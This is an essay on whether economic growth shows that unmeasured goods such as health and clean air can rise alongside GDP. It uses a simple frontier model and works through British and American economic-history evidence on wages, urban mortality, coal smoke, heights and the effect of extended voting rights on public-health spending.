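# Economic growth as evidence that unmeasured goods can rise alongside measured output

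## What GDP leaves out, and three ways the omitted goods could still rise

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Most governments treat it as the main measure of how an economy is doing. "Economic growth" usually means a rise in GDP adjusted for inflation, and "output" means that adjusted total. GDP leaves out much that people value, such as health, free time, clean air and wildlife. It undervalues other things, such as a new medicine that cures more patients than the old one at the same price. The term "unmeasured goods" covers both kinds.

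Over the past two centuries, output has multiplied in the countries that industrialised, while some unmeasured goods improved and others got worse. A common worry about proxies, the measures people pursue in place of what they want, is that pushing hard enough on an incomplete one will ruin whatever it omits. Theorists of artificial intelligence have proved a version of this claim as theorems about incomplete objectives. Economic growth looks like a large counterexample, but whether it is one depends on why the unmeasured goods rose where they did.

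### Where the boundary runs

The word "final" in the definition prevents double counting. *Gross Domestic Product*, an explainer from PNNL, a US national laboratory, gives the example of a coat. The coat counts toward GDP, but the fabric, dyes, buttons and zippers used to make it do not, because the coat's price already covers their cost.

Statisticians also need a rule for which activities to count, and they call the resulting line the production boundary. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, leaves out parents' care of their own children, volunteer work and all illegal activity, among other things (BEA 2020). It also leaves out cooking and cleaning at home, which it values in a separate account, *Household Production Economic Statistics*. The international rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), draws much the same line. *National accounts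 and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a UN Statistics Division draft chapter for the SNA's 2025 edition, puts unpaid housework outside the boundary, along with benefits that people draw from nature and from their ties to one another. Forests therefore add nothing to GDP by filtering air, nor do wetlands by regulating water. A UN Statistics Division paper on the new edition notes that the standard balance sheet of a country's assets also omits ecosystems.

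GDP often counts only part of what people think of as one thing. It includes a hospital's services but not the patient's health, and a flight to the coast but not the week of leisure that follows. What a worker has learned appears only through the pay it brings, because the national accounts, as the UN Statistics Division explains, put no value on the stock of skill itself.

Work can also cross the boundary without anyone doing anything different. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Calculating GDP* repeats an old line among economists that GDP falls when a person marries the household cook, because the cook makes the same meals without a wage. The reverse happened in the twentieth century. As women took paid jobs, some of them hired others for the housework and childcare they had once done unpaid, and a City University of New York (CUNY) textbook points out that those hired hours added to GDP.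 Some recorded growth is therefore work that moved from the home to the market.

Goods inside the boundary, such as a smartphone app or a better drug, belong in GDP but are hard to value accurately. *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*, an article by Klyuev and Tebrake for the International Monetary Fund, says that the 2025 rules capture digital services more fully than the 2008 rules did. Better methods can shrink this kind of error, but they won't bring clean air or leisure into GDP while the boundary stays where it is.

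### Kuznets's warning

Simon Kuznets, who built the first official American accounts, saw most of this. When the Great Depression began, Washington had no reliable measure of how far the economy had fallen. BEA's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) traces the official accounts to a 1932 Senate resolution, in which Senator Robert La Follette directed the Commerce Department to report on national income. La Follette thought that federal spending could end the slump, and he wanted to know where to send the money. Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, ran the study, and the Senate received it in January 1934. It measured national income, an older measure related to GDP that counts the market value of the year's goods and services minus the goods used up in making them.

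Kuznets warned in the opening chapter that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (quoted in Johnston 2026, *Beyond GDP*). *GDP*, a commentary on the 1934 text by Policy Research in Macroeconomics, describes two of the mistakes he had in mind: inferring that a 30 percent fall in income means a 30 percent fall in welfare, and inferring that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off. Kuznets thought such statements could be true only with a long string of "ifs" attached.

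One reason was that his total omitted the services of family members, which he thought were very large. It also subtracted nothing from earnings for the strain and unpleasantness of work, so if a country raised its income by wearing its people out, the total would show only the gain. Judging welfare from the total also required knowing who received the income.

That last reason concerns the goods that GDP does include. GDP weights each want by the money spent on it, so a want with no money behind it has no weight. Johnston contrasts a dollar that a very poor household spends on food and clothing with a dollar of a hundred-dollar restaurant dinner. The two dollars matter very differently to the people who spend them, but they add the same amount to GDP. Kuznets noticed that prices themselves reflect the distribution of income. In a country with a rich upper class, personal services to the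 rich fetch more than the same services would in a more equal country.

In 1937 Simon Kuznets wrote that the national accounts should subtract whatever does people a disservice, starting with spending on armaments, in a passage that *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* takes from the economist Diane Coyle. But according to the *History of the NIPA's*, an official account of the US national income and product accounts, entry into the Second World War increased the demand for figures that planners could use, and planners wanted to know what the country could produce, including tanks. The cold war kept up that demand, and The Guardian's *The man who invented GDP* describes Kuznets as having lost the argument. A post on the economics website Econlib gives wartime America as an example of what followed. GDP rose steeply with government spending while consumer goods were scarce and people grew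 their own food. The post gives no figures for living standards, so it illustrates that GDP and living standards can diverge but not how far they did.

Statisticians have repeated the caution ever since. The UN Statistics Division writes in the opening chapter of its draft 2025 rulebook that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being". People still use it as one. In *Production and Welfare*, Jorgenson (2017) argues that they do so because the national accounts contained no measure of welfare, so users took the closest number available.

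Kuznets warned that a rise in income does not show whether welfare rose. In 1967 the British economist E. J. Mishan made a stronger claim, according to Policy Research in Macroeconomics, when he argued that output could expand while the welfare of the population declined. The worry about proxies is that the omitted goods must fall if a society pursues output hard enough, which is a stronger claim than either.

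### Two goods and one frontier

A small model shows what the answer turns on. Suppose that people care about two things only, output y and clean air e, and that their resources and knowledge limit what they can have of both together:

y² + e² ≤ R²

R stands for resources and knowledge. The best attainable combinations of the two goods lie on a quarter circle of radius R, called the frontier. Moving along the frontier to get more of one good means getting less of the other.

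At R = 10, the society is at (8, 6), with 8 units of output and 6 of clean air. This point is on the frontier, since 64 + 36 = 100. If R doubles to 20, the society can move to (16, 12) and have twice as much of each. It can also move to about (19.5, 4.4), where output has more than doubled but the air is dirtier than before, or to (20, 0), the most output possible and no clean air. All three points are on the new frontier, so doubling R makes it possible for both goods to rise but does not determine whether they do.

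Most points on the new frontier, those with output between 8 and about 19.1, have more output and cleaner air than the old position. The air ends up worse than before only if the society pursues roughly the last 5 percent of attainable output. The clean air lost with each further increase in output also rises steeply. Raising output from 16 to 16.5 uses up 0.7 units of clean air, while raising it from 19.5 to 20 uses up all of the remaining 4.4. How far a society raises output therefore matters much more than whether it raises output at all. The exact numbers come from the arbitrary choice of a circle, but on any frontier that bows outward, equal increases in output use up more and more clean air.

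The society started at (8, 6) even though (10, 0) was available, so something was already keeping it from pursuing output alone.

### Expansion, complementarity and steering

An unmeasured good can rise alongside output through three mechanisms, and the model has room for each.

Expansion moves the frontier outward, making more of every good possible. A household that buys a washing machine gains several hours a week, which its members can spend on paid work, rest or both. The machine doesn't affect which they choose. Expansion also makes the choice less painful. With R at 10, a society with 8 units of output and 6 of clean air must give up 2 units of output to get 8 of clean air. With R at 20, it can have the cleaner air and more than double its output.

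Complementarity means that an unmeasured good helps produce measured output. A haulage firm lets its drivers sleep because tired drivers crash lorries, and would do so even if its owners cared nothing for the drivers. In the model, suppose that dirty air makes workers ill. They work at full strength with at least 6 units of clean air. Below 6, output falls in proportion, so it halves at 3 units and stops at zero. A planner who cares only about output will now avoid the corner. At R = 10, the best choice for output alone is exactly (8, 6), which would explain the odd starting point even if nobody valued clean air for its own sake.

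After the doubling, at R = 20, the same planner gets the most output at about (19.1, 6). Output has more than doubled, but the air is no better than before, because air beyond the sixth unit does nothing for production. Complementarity protects a good only up to the level at which more of it stops helping production. It does not protect things that never helped production, which may include a good deal of wildlife.

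Steering means people changing what society pursues, through purchases, votes, protest, law or a new measure. For example, residents downwind of a dye works complain to the council, and the council makes the owner fit a filter. In the model, steering moves the society along the new frontier to (16, 12), where output is about 3 units lower than under the planner's choice. A purchase has influence in proportion to the money spent, just as it does in GDP, whereas each voter counts once in an election. A family that cannot afford to move away from the dye works can still steer by signing the complaint, provided that somebody has to answer it.

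These mechanisms can produce identical data, so correlation cannot separate them. A historian might find that a country's output and clean air rose from (8, 6) to (16, 12) over a century. One explanation is that citizens always wanted clean air and kept voting for it. Another is that work became more delicate, so that a labour force which once needed 6 units of clean air to work at full strength now needs 12. In that case, a planner who cares only about output would also choose (16, 12). The figures fit both explanations equally well, and more decades of the same kind of data would not help to distinguish them.

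Health can also rise alongside output without growth being the cause. A cheap vaccine lengthens lives, and the healthier workers then produce more, so a chart of income against life expectancy will make it look as if growth lengthened lives. Or a single discovery may raise both output and health without either causing the other.

The two imagined countries would make different choices only if conditions changed. If machines took over the work and needed no clean air, the planner would move to (20, 0) and the voters would stay where they were. Real evidence has to come from similar cases: places where output grew while the people affected could not make a government respond, places where it grew without depending on their health or skill, and goods that nobody needed for production and few people would pay for.

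## Early industrial growth, 1760 to 1870: richer countries, shorter and sicker people

Between 1760 and 1870 Britain became the first industrial country, while most of the people who worked in its mills and lived in its new towns had no vote. Even after the Reform Act of 1832, only about 20 percent of men could vote, according to Szreter in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*. The period is therefore an early test of what growth does for people who have little influence over their government. Historians have disagreed about the answer since the 1840s. Optimists hold that ordinary lives improved along with output, and pessimists hold that they stagnated or got worse. Each side has better evidence for some goods and decades than for others.

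### Engels' pause

Wages are part of GDP, so they are not an unmeasured good. But output per worker does not show who receives the income, which was one of Kuznets's complaints. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English workers staying poor while their employers grew rich, and Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, finds that the national figures largely bear him out. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent. The average real wage, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen's annual growth rates place the worst of it in the first three decades of the nineteenth century:

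| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to the new machinery, which made capital more valuable. The return on capital rose from near 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, and capital's share of national income rose from about 20 to over 40 percent. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent to around half. Because saving came mostly out of profits and rents, the high profits paid for more mills and machines. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, and from then on wages rose with productivity. In this model the pause was part of how growth happened, since the money workers did not receive financed the investment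 that later raised their pay.

The main optimist on wages is Gregory Clark, who estimates that wages grew faster and GDP more slowly than in the series Allen uses. Together, his figures imply that manual workers were the winners of the industrial revolution. Allen considers neither series an improvement on the older ones. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, challenges Allen differently. He accepts that workers' buying power lagged behind output but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true because a wage can be adjusted for the prices of what workers buy or of what they make. A weaver's pay might buy no more bread than before but much more of the cloth he makes, if cloth has become cheaper and bread has not. On Crafts's reading, workers gained little because the things they bought became dearer relative to the things they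 made, not because employers took a larger share of income. Allen and Crafts disagree about who gained, but on either account growth did little to raise what a worker's wage could buy. Hours of work probably rose as well.

### Life expectancy in the towns

English life expectancy rose in the first decades of industrialisation, between about 1760 and 1820, even as people moved into towns where death rates were higher. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, attributes part of this gain to smallpox control, at first through isolation and inoculation and after 1800 through vaccination. Economic growth therefore cannot explain the whole gain.

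National life expectancy then stopped improving. It stayed at around 40 years from about 1820 to 1870, while the urban population grew from 4.2 to 14.0 million, according to *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*. In *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends*, Szreter and Mooney (2020) defend their 1998 finding that death rates in fast-growing industrial towns rose in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. They had put life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people at 29 to 30 years during the 1830s and 1840s, about ten years below the national figure. For around 1841, they gave 25.7 years for Liverpool and 25.3 for Manchester.

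A life expectancy of 25 reflects the deaths of small children and does not mean that adults usually died at 25. In the Manchester registration district between 1838 and 1844, according to Davenport's figures, 235 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, and 274 of every 1,000 who survived that year died before they were five.

Davenport doubts that life expectancy suddenly collapsed. She points out that the estimate for the 1830s rests entirely on burial records from Glasgow, and the one for the 1840s on Liverpool and Manchester alone. The Liverpool figure comes from a single year, and the Manchester figure leaves out the district's healthier rural edges. She gets 27 years for Liverpool and 28 for Manchester when she uses seven years of deaths and whole districts. The average for seven large towns was 33 years in 1838–44, was still 33 in the 1850s and 1860s, and reached 39 only in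 the 1890s.

Davenport also finds that deaths among children aged one to four rose in the countryside. In the remote Devon parish of Morchard Bishop, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth in 1825–37. In the mostly rural districts around it, the figure for 1838–44 was 86. The two areas do not match exactly but had similarly low population densities. She attributes much of the wider rise to scarlet fever, which seems to have become more lethal around 1830 for biological reasons and milder again after about 1870.

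Szreter and Mooney argue that scarlet fever came too late to explain a crisis that began in the 1830s. They date its first significant impact to the 1840s and its deadliest effects to the 1850s and after, and they blame local politics and neglected public health instead. Davenport replied in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* with new evidence that the disease was already a major killer of children by the late 1830s. She also found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy, even using Szreter and Mooney's method.

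Scarlet fever could account for a real part of the worsening in deaths at ages one to four, but for little of the gap between Manchester and the countryside. In the burial records that Davenport uses, the disease accounts for about 7 percent of deaths at those ages in Manchester between 1830 and 1844. If it had killed almost nobody before, it would have raised deaths at those ages by about 8 percent. By the 1860s its national share was nearly 15 percent, which would imply a rise of about 17 percent on the same assumption.

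Stockholm's economy and population grew little in the first half of the nineteenth century, yet deaths among its young children also rose in the 1840s, which suggests that industrial growth did not cause all of the British rise. Mid-eighteenth-century London, where 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died, was deadlier than the industrial towns. Optimists can also cite Gindelsky and Jedwab (2022), who collected birth and death rates for 142 large cities in 35 countries between 1700 and 1950 and found that mortality in the cities of industrialising countries fell faster than fertility during the industrial era. Their death rates are crude (deaths per head of population), so they look lower in a city full of young adult migrants. Neither Davenport nor her opponents find a sustained improvement in the large English towns before the 1870s.

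### What coal smoke cost

Early factories ran mostly on water power, but coal had replaced it by the middle of the nineteenth century. Britain burned an average of 65 million tons of coal a year between 1852 and 1862. Industry used most of it, often in the middle of towns because workers needed to live within walking distance of the mill.

Nobody measured air pollution at the time, so Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, infer it from the industries in each district and the amount of coal each industry typically burned. Smoky districts were also crowded and poor, so simply comparing death rates would overstate the effect of smoke. Beach and Hanlon therefore use wind patterns, since places downwind of the furnaces got the smoke but were not necessarily as crowded or poor. For 1851–60 they find that a one standard deviation increase in coal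 use, roughly the difference between a typical district and a distinctly smoky one, raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 percent. Industrial coal explains about a third of the gap between urban and rural death rates, a gap that scarlet fever does not help explain.

Smoke also slowed the growth of towns. In *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, Hanlon (2016) studied 31 English cities from 1851 to 1911. He predicted each city's employment growth from its initial mix of industries and the national growth of those industries, and found that cities with fast-rising coal use fell short of the prediction. Coal use growing one standard deviation faster than average reduced a city's employment growth over two decades by 21 to 26 percentage points, about half the average city's growth. He estimates that if coal use had grown 10 percent less over the whole period, the 31 cities would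 have had 1.5 million more residents by 1911.

The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1981 that the harm from smoke was trivial. According to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, he reasoned that workers moved to smoky towns without demanding much extra pay, so they cannot have minded the smoke very much. Hanlon replies that smoke also made workers less productive. If a worker wants an extra shilling a week to live under the smoke, but the smoke makes his labour worth a shilling less to an employer, the town may pay no premium even though the smoke is doing a great deal of harm. The harm will show up in employment instead, because both effects leave the town with fewer workers. This seems a good answer to Williamson, though the evidence that smoke lowered productivity comes from wages and rents in 1905, and Hanlon calls it tentative.

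A parliamentary commission reported in 1871 that simple improvements could cut industrial coal use substantially. Few firms made these cheap changes because coal was inexpensive, regulation was weak and other people bore most of the damage from burning it.

### Why Americans got shorter

Average height gives historians evidence about childhood conditions where few other records survive. A child's body uses food first to stay alive, work and fight infection, and grows with what is left over. Bad food or repeated illness can therefore leave a person shorter for life. Genes explain much of the difference in height between people, but a population's genes change too slowly to shift its average height within a generation, unless migration changes who belongs to it.

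American men in the early nineteenth century were the tallest in the world. The usual estimate is that native-born white men born around 1860 were about an inch (2.5 centimetres) shorter than those born around 1830, although the economy grew rapidly in between. Economic historians call this the antebellum (pre-Civil War) puzzle. Britain may have had a similar decline. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes a broad fall in the height of soldiers born in southern Britain, from the mid-eighteenth century to a low around 1855.

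One explanation is the price of food. Productivity rose faster in American industry than on farms, and food became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Production of wheat, pork and beef per person fell after 1840, and diets did not recover until about 1870. A family might sensibly have responded to those prices by buying less meat and more cloth, but the children who grew less as a result did not make that choice.

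Disease is another possible cause. Death rates rose in New York, Boston, New Orleans and Philadelphia in the second quarter of the century, though apparently not in Baltimore. Davenport also reports an argument by Michael Haines and colleagues that trade spread the problem to the countryside. As farming districts were drawn into national markets, people there were exposed to more infections and sold food they had once eaten themselves.

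Widening inequality could also have reduced average height, even if the total food supply did not fall. An extra meal adds more to a hungry child's height than to a well-fed child's, so average height falls if the poor eat less and the rich eat more. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to tell from height data how much of the one-inch decline each accounts for, since all of them would have made men shorter.

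Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, question whether average height fell at all. Much of the evidence comes from men who volunteered for the army, and the kind of man who volunteers depends on what other work he could get. In a hypothetical country, half the men are 70 inches tall and half are 66, and the taller men can earn more because they were healthier as children. In bad times both groups enlist at the same rate, and the recruits average 68 inches. In good times many of the taller men find better work, so only one recruit in four is tall and the average recruit is 67 inches, even though nobody in the country has become shorter.

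Bodenhorn and colleagues reviewed more than 150 studies and found that falling heights appear mainly in samples open to this kind of selection. They also tested four samples that gave rise to the puzzle and found compelling evidence of selection. *Caveat Lector* applies the same test to prisoners, freed slaves and college students, and finds selection in every case.

Defenders of the puzzle reply that height researchers had long adjusted for visible differences among recruits, such as where they lived, but the objection also concerns differences that no record shows. Economic historians who use recruits' census records to help model the decision to enlist still find that heights fell, though by less. The rise in city death rates also supports the puzzle and does not depend on who joined the army. However, Davenport notes that French and Swedish conscripts grew taller through the century even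 though childhood mortality rose in those countries too. Conscription reaches many men who would never volunteer, so one would expect this contrast if volunteering had distorted the American figures, but France and Sweden also industrialised differently. American heights probably fell, but by less than the full inch.

### Why expansion was not enough

Growth had made a better combination of goods possible, since a country that could build steam engines could also have burned less coal in them. Complementarity protects only what production needs, and it did little to bring about this better combination. Smoke made workers less productive, but a mill owner who cleaned up his own chimney would have paid the whole cost and shared the benefit with every other firm in town. Migrants also kept arriving from the countryside, Ireland and Scotland, so an employer could usually replace a sick worker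 more cheaply than he could keep one well.

Government also did little to steer the gains from growth, and some of what it did worked against the poor. Szreter reports that the New Poor Law of 1834 cut spending on poor relief from about 2 percent of national income to 1 percent, when few of the people who might need relief could vote. He concludes that growth creates the potential for better health but "offers no guarantee of this whatsoever".

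That conclusion holds even if Davenport is right that a change in a microbe did much of the damage. Allen's growth rates imply that British output per worker rose by more than half between 1820 and 1870, but that growth did not reverse the rise in deaths among young children, whatever started it. Growth alone also did not stop the air from getting dirtier for about two generations.

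## Votes, sewers and child survival from the 1860s onward

English life expectancy stayed near 40 years for half a century, then began to rise rapidly around 1871. Scholars offer three main explanations. Thomas McKeown credited better food, bought with rising incomes. Simon Szreter credits town politics after more men got the vote. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1999 that governments brought about the rise by applying new knowledge of disease, and that markets would not have done so.

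In McKeown's account, expansion was enough because people became richer and ate better. Szreter's account depends on steering, particularly through political voice, the power of affected people to make a government respond. Easterlin's account depends on government action but doesn't explain why a government would act.

### Food, public works or politics

McKeown examined the recorded causes of death in England and Wales and found that most of the decline in deaths came from airborne diseases, which clean water and sewers should hardly affect. He also ruled out medical advances, which left nutrition as the explanation. Easterlin points out in *How Beneficent is the Market?* that McKeown had no direct evidence of what individuals ate.

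Szreter re-examined the airborne diseases, whose death rates had not all moved together, and concluded that the sanitation diseases had mattered most. Sewers may also prevent some airborne deaths, because typhoid survivors are more likely to die later of other causes. Easterlin notes that mortality among British troops stationed at home fell rapidly in the middle of the century although their diet changed very little, but conditions in barracks differed from those in slums. In McKeown's favour, Allen's wage series shows real wages rising fastest after 1860, so workers could afford more food in the decades when mortality fell.

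Easterlin bases his own case on comparing countries. Life expectancy began to rise quickly in England and Sweden within about four years of each other, although modern economic growth had started some 75 years apart in the two countries. The same rise began in France around 1893, Japan in 1923, Brazil around 1940 and India around 1945. Across the six countries, the starting dates for life expectancy span about seven decades, while those for economic growth span seventeen decades.

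Easterlin explains the difference using the demographer Samuel Preston's curve relating life expectancy to income. A country that gets richer moves along the curve. A country that learns to vaccinate or to protect its water gets longer lives at the same income, so the curve shifts up. He argues that the curve was almost flat for much of the nineteenth century, because growth also crowded people into unhealthy cities. Most of the later gain therefore had to come from the shift. New medical knowledge expands what a society can have, but it is different from the knowledge used to build the mills.

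Markets were poor at putting that knowledge to use. Private companies sold piped water almost entirely to middle- and upper-income households. In Burton-on-Trent, working-class families of five or more bought an average of nine buckets a week for all purposes. A dealer in human waste in Greenock kept a hundred cubic yards of it beside a public street and always held some back, because older dung fetched a higher price. The neighbours who caught fevers had no part in the sale. Even the rich could not buy safety, because water that looks clean can carry disease. Easterlin's argument seems right for sewers and water, but it establishes only that collective action was needed, which an autocrat or a far-sighted elite could also have organised.

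In *Health and Wealth*, Szreter blames the Municipal Reform Act of 1835 for giving control of the towns to shopkeepers and other small property holders, who refused to pay for costly public works even though official statistics showed how deadly their towns were. Parliament pressed them with a Public Health Act in 1848, but most rebuffed it. In 1869 Parliament extended the municipal vote to many working men. Joseph Chamberlain, a Birmingham industrialist, then saw that he could win elections on a programme of public spending by appealing to workers rather than to the small ratepayers.

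Large employers joined this alliance because a healthier workforce was more productive, so complementarity is part of Szreter's explanation as well. Employers had also wanted healthy workers before 1869, but according to Szreter they lacked a majority then.

### Did new voters pay for the sewers?

In 1865 the share of adult men on the electoral roll for town elections ranged from 11.4 percent in one borough to 82 percent in another. The share depended heavily on how officials treated lodgers and tenants whose landlords paid the local property tax for them. Researchers can therefore compare spending under different electorates.

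In *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008) compared voting rights with spending on water, sewers and streets in about 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. Spending was lowest where about 40 percent of men could vote, and higher where the share was smaller or larger. They argue that a wealthy elite was willing to spend, that lower-middle-class voters cut spending because the property tax fell heavily on them, and that working-class voters returned supporters of spending to power. This fits Szreter's account closely.

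Aidt and colleagues' main estimates compare each borough with itself over time and allow for differences in its tax base. But a borough's own politics could affect both who voted and what the council spent, so they also use the national reforms of 1869 and 1882, which no single borough chose. Because these reforms reached every borough at once, this approach cannot separate the effect of wider voting from that of other national changes, including rising incomes. It also rests on only 77 observations. Oddly, they describe spending in the raw 1871 figures for 21 boroughs as highest in the middle of the range, the reverse of a U, though this may be a slip of wording.

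Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, finds the reverse pattern in a larger dataset of annual accounts for 150 towns between 1867 and 1900. Spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, peaked when about half of adult men could vote, and then fell as poorer men gained the vote. The fall reached about 25 percent of the median town's spending per head. Chapman reran the earlier analysis and traced the disagreement to his fuller data.

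He also found that taxes and spending grew more slowly in towns where the reforms of 1869–78 gave poor people the vote than in towns where they did not. Of the English studies, this one best separates the effect of political voice from that of income. He compared towns within the same year, so national income growth cannot explain the result, and allowing for each town's taxable wealth changes the main pattern little.

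Poor people had reasons to vote against sewers. Town councils could not legally provide schooling or poor relief, so a poor majority could not use them to redistribute money. It could only buy public works, and it had to pay part of the cost. A family short of food may reasonably prefer lower taxes and more bread, a choice roughly in line with McKeown's theory that better nutrition was the main cause of falling mortality.

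Chapman's result is hard to reconcile with Szreter's argument. In the typical town, half of adult men could already vote before 1869, and about three-quarters of towns were past that level immediately after the reforms. So in most places, extending the vote further would have held spending back while other forces pushed it up. Chamberlain's Birmingham may have been unusual. The comparison between towns would miss a change that 1869 brought everywhere at once, such as a new style of politics that spread from Birmingham. But Szreter's mechanism works through each town's own voters, so its effect should appear in the comparison.

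### What the sewers did for death rates

Sanitary works seem to have saved lives, whoever voted for them. Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s Hull was spending about £6.60 per head a year on such works and Sunderland £3.20, and life expectancy was three years higher in Hull.

Chapman (2018), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900*, extends this comparison to towns across England and Wales, using their outstanding loans to measure what they had built. In a simple correlation, towns that borrowed more had higher death rates, probably because unhealthy towns had more to fix. But when he compares each district with itself over time and allows for the national trend, investment explains about 30 percent of the fall in mortality.

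That figure could be too low if towns built sewers when they expected more deaths. Chapman therefore uses investment in the previous decade to predict investment in the current one, which raises the share to as much as 60 percent. He admits this method is problematic because earlier investment may be linked to current deaths in other ways. The lower figure looks safer. Other checks also support it, since investment had no detectable relation to deaths in childbirth or from violence, or to mortality in the rural parts of the same districts.

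In the same estimates, a town's taxable property per head had almost no effect on its death rate. This counts against the idea that richer towns simply became healthier, but it is a weak test of McKeown's argument about diet. Property values are a poor measure of what workers ate, and Chapman removes the national trend, which would include any general improvement in diet.

*Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910* shows that deaths from typhus and typhoid, and from tuberculosis of the lungs, fell in parallel in town and country. If urban sewers had caused most of the decline, deaths should have fallen faster in the towns. Yet Chapman credits infrastructure with roughly the whole fall in waterborne deaths, including typhoid, between 1871 and 1900. Diarrhoeal deaths did follow a different course in towns, so the sanitary explanation is stronger for them. This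 evidence concerns whether public works reduced deaths and does not test whether votes produced the works.

### The dispute over clean water in America

American cities seemed to offer clearer evidence, because each began to filter or chlorinate its water at a known date. In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller compared death rates in 13 cities before and after those dates. They credited clean water with 43 percent of the fall in total mortality between 1900 and 1936, and with 74 percent of the fall in infant mortality. Researchers widely cited the infant result.

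Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, rechecked the data and found that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong. Correcting them reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality from about 35 percent to about 12 percent. Cutler and Miller (2020), in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, accept the correction but still credit filtration with 38 percent of the decline in total mortality.

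The remaining disagreement is largely about how many people lived in each city. Calculating a death rate requires a population figure, and the census counted people only once a decade. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller use official rates, which were calculated by assuming that each city kept adding people at the previous decade's pace. Detroit grew much faster, so its official death rate for 1917 was 1,894 per 100,000, while a population estimate based on the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives 1,405. When Cutler and Miller use population estimates based on both censuses, their estimated effect of filtration on total mortality falls from about 12 percent to 8 percent.

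They reply that neither method is ideal and that their original result lies within the statistical margin of error. They also tried all 8,192 combinations of the disputed dates for filtration and chlorination, and none moved the result outside that margin. This is a fair defence on the dates, but the Detroit population figures favour their critics. Anderson and colleagues also note that later work by Cutler and different co-authors put the effect at about 4 percent.

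*Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) covers 25 American cities from 1900 to 1940 and associates water filtration with an 11 to 12 percent reduction in infant mortality. It finds no contribution from chlorination, sewage treatment or rules on the purity of milk. Clean water helped babies, but most of the American decline remains unexplained, and better food is one possible cause. Even the original estimates could not have shown that voters were responsible, because the study dates waterworks and not changes in the electorate.

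### More voters at the same income

Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) tests the effect of political voice on child survival more directly. American states gave women the vote at different dates between 1869 and 1920, so Miller could compare changes in child mortality between states that had just done so and states that had not. Local spending on public health rose sharply after women gained the vote, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. The entire reduction was in deaths from infectious diseases that cleaner habits can prevent.

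A suffrage law does not immediately make a state richer, so income is unlikely to explain a sudden change. A reforming mood is harder to rule out, because a state that gave women the vote might have spent more on health anyway. The Nineteenth Amendment helps address this problem because it extended the vote to women nationally in 1920, including in states that had not chosen to do so. Miller attributes the gains to door-to-door campaigns that taught mothers hygiene. These campaigns did not depend on filtration plants, so the dispute over his work with Cutler does not undermine this explanation.

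The clearest case comes from Brazil, which changed how people voted. Paper ballots required voters to write a candidate's name or number, and those who read and wrote poorly often left them blank or filled them in wrongly. Electronic machines displayed the candidate's photograph. In the 1998 state and national elections, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used the machines. Smaller municipalities first used them for state and national elections in 2002.

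Thomas Fujiwara, in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. A town with 40,000 voters and one with 41,000 should otherwise be similar, including in income. The machines reduced the number of uncounted votes by more than 10 percent of turnout. In effect, they enfranchised these voters, most of whom were less educated, without any change in the law.

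The evidence on health is less direct, because state governments made the spending decisions that Fujiwara studied. He compared states that had more of their voters in large municipalities, and so got most of the change in 1998, with states that got it in 2002. Spending shifted towards health care as the voting machines were introduced. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while more educated mothers had no such gains. A boom in the richer states could explain an improvement in 1998, but not why the other states caught up after the machines covered all their voters in 2002. With only 27 state-level governments, the estimates cannot be very precise, but this design separates the effect of political voice from that of income better than any of the others.

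Poor voters increased health spending in Brazil but reduced sanitary spending in England, most likely because of who benefited and who paid. Public health care in Brazil mainly benefits the poor. An English sewer benefited the whole town, but the property tax that paid for it took a larger share of a small income than of a large one. In both countries, policy moved towards what the new voters wanted, which was not always what would have kept most of them alive.

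### People without a vote

India was under British rule when English towns built their sewers. Its rapid rise in life expectancy began only around 1945, about 75 years after England's and two years before independence. The lack of votes may have delayed this rise, but income per head also grew little, if at all, in the first half of the twentieth century, so it is unclear from India's case which mattered more. Brazil's rise began around 1940, under a dictatorship, so elections were not necessary for one.

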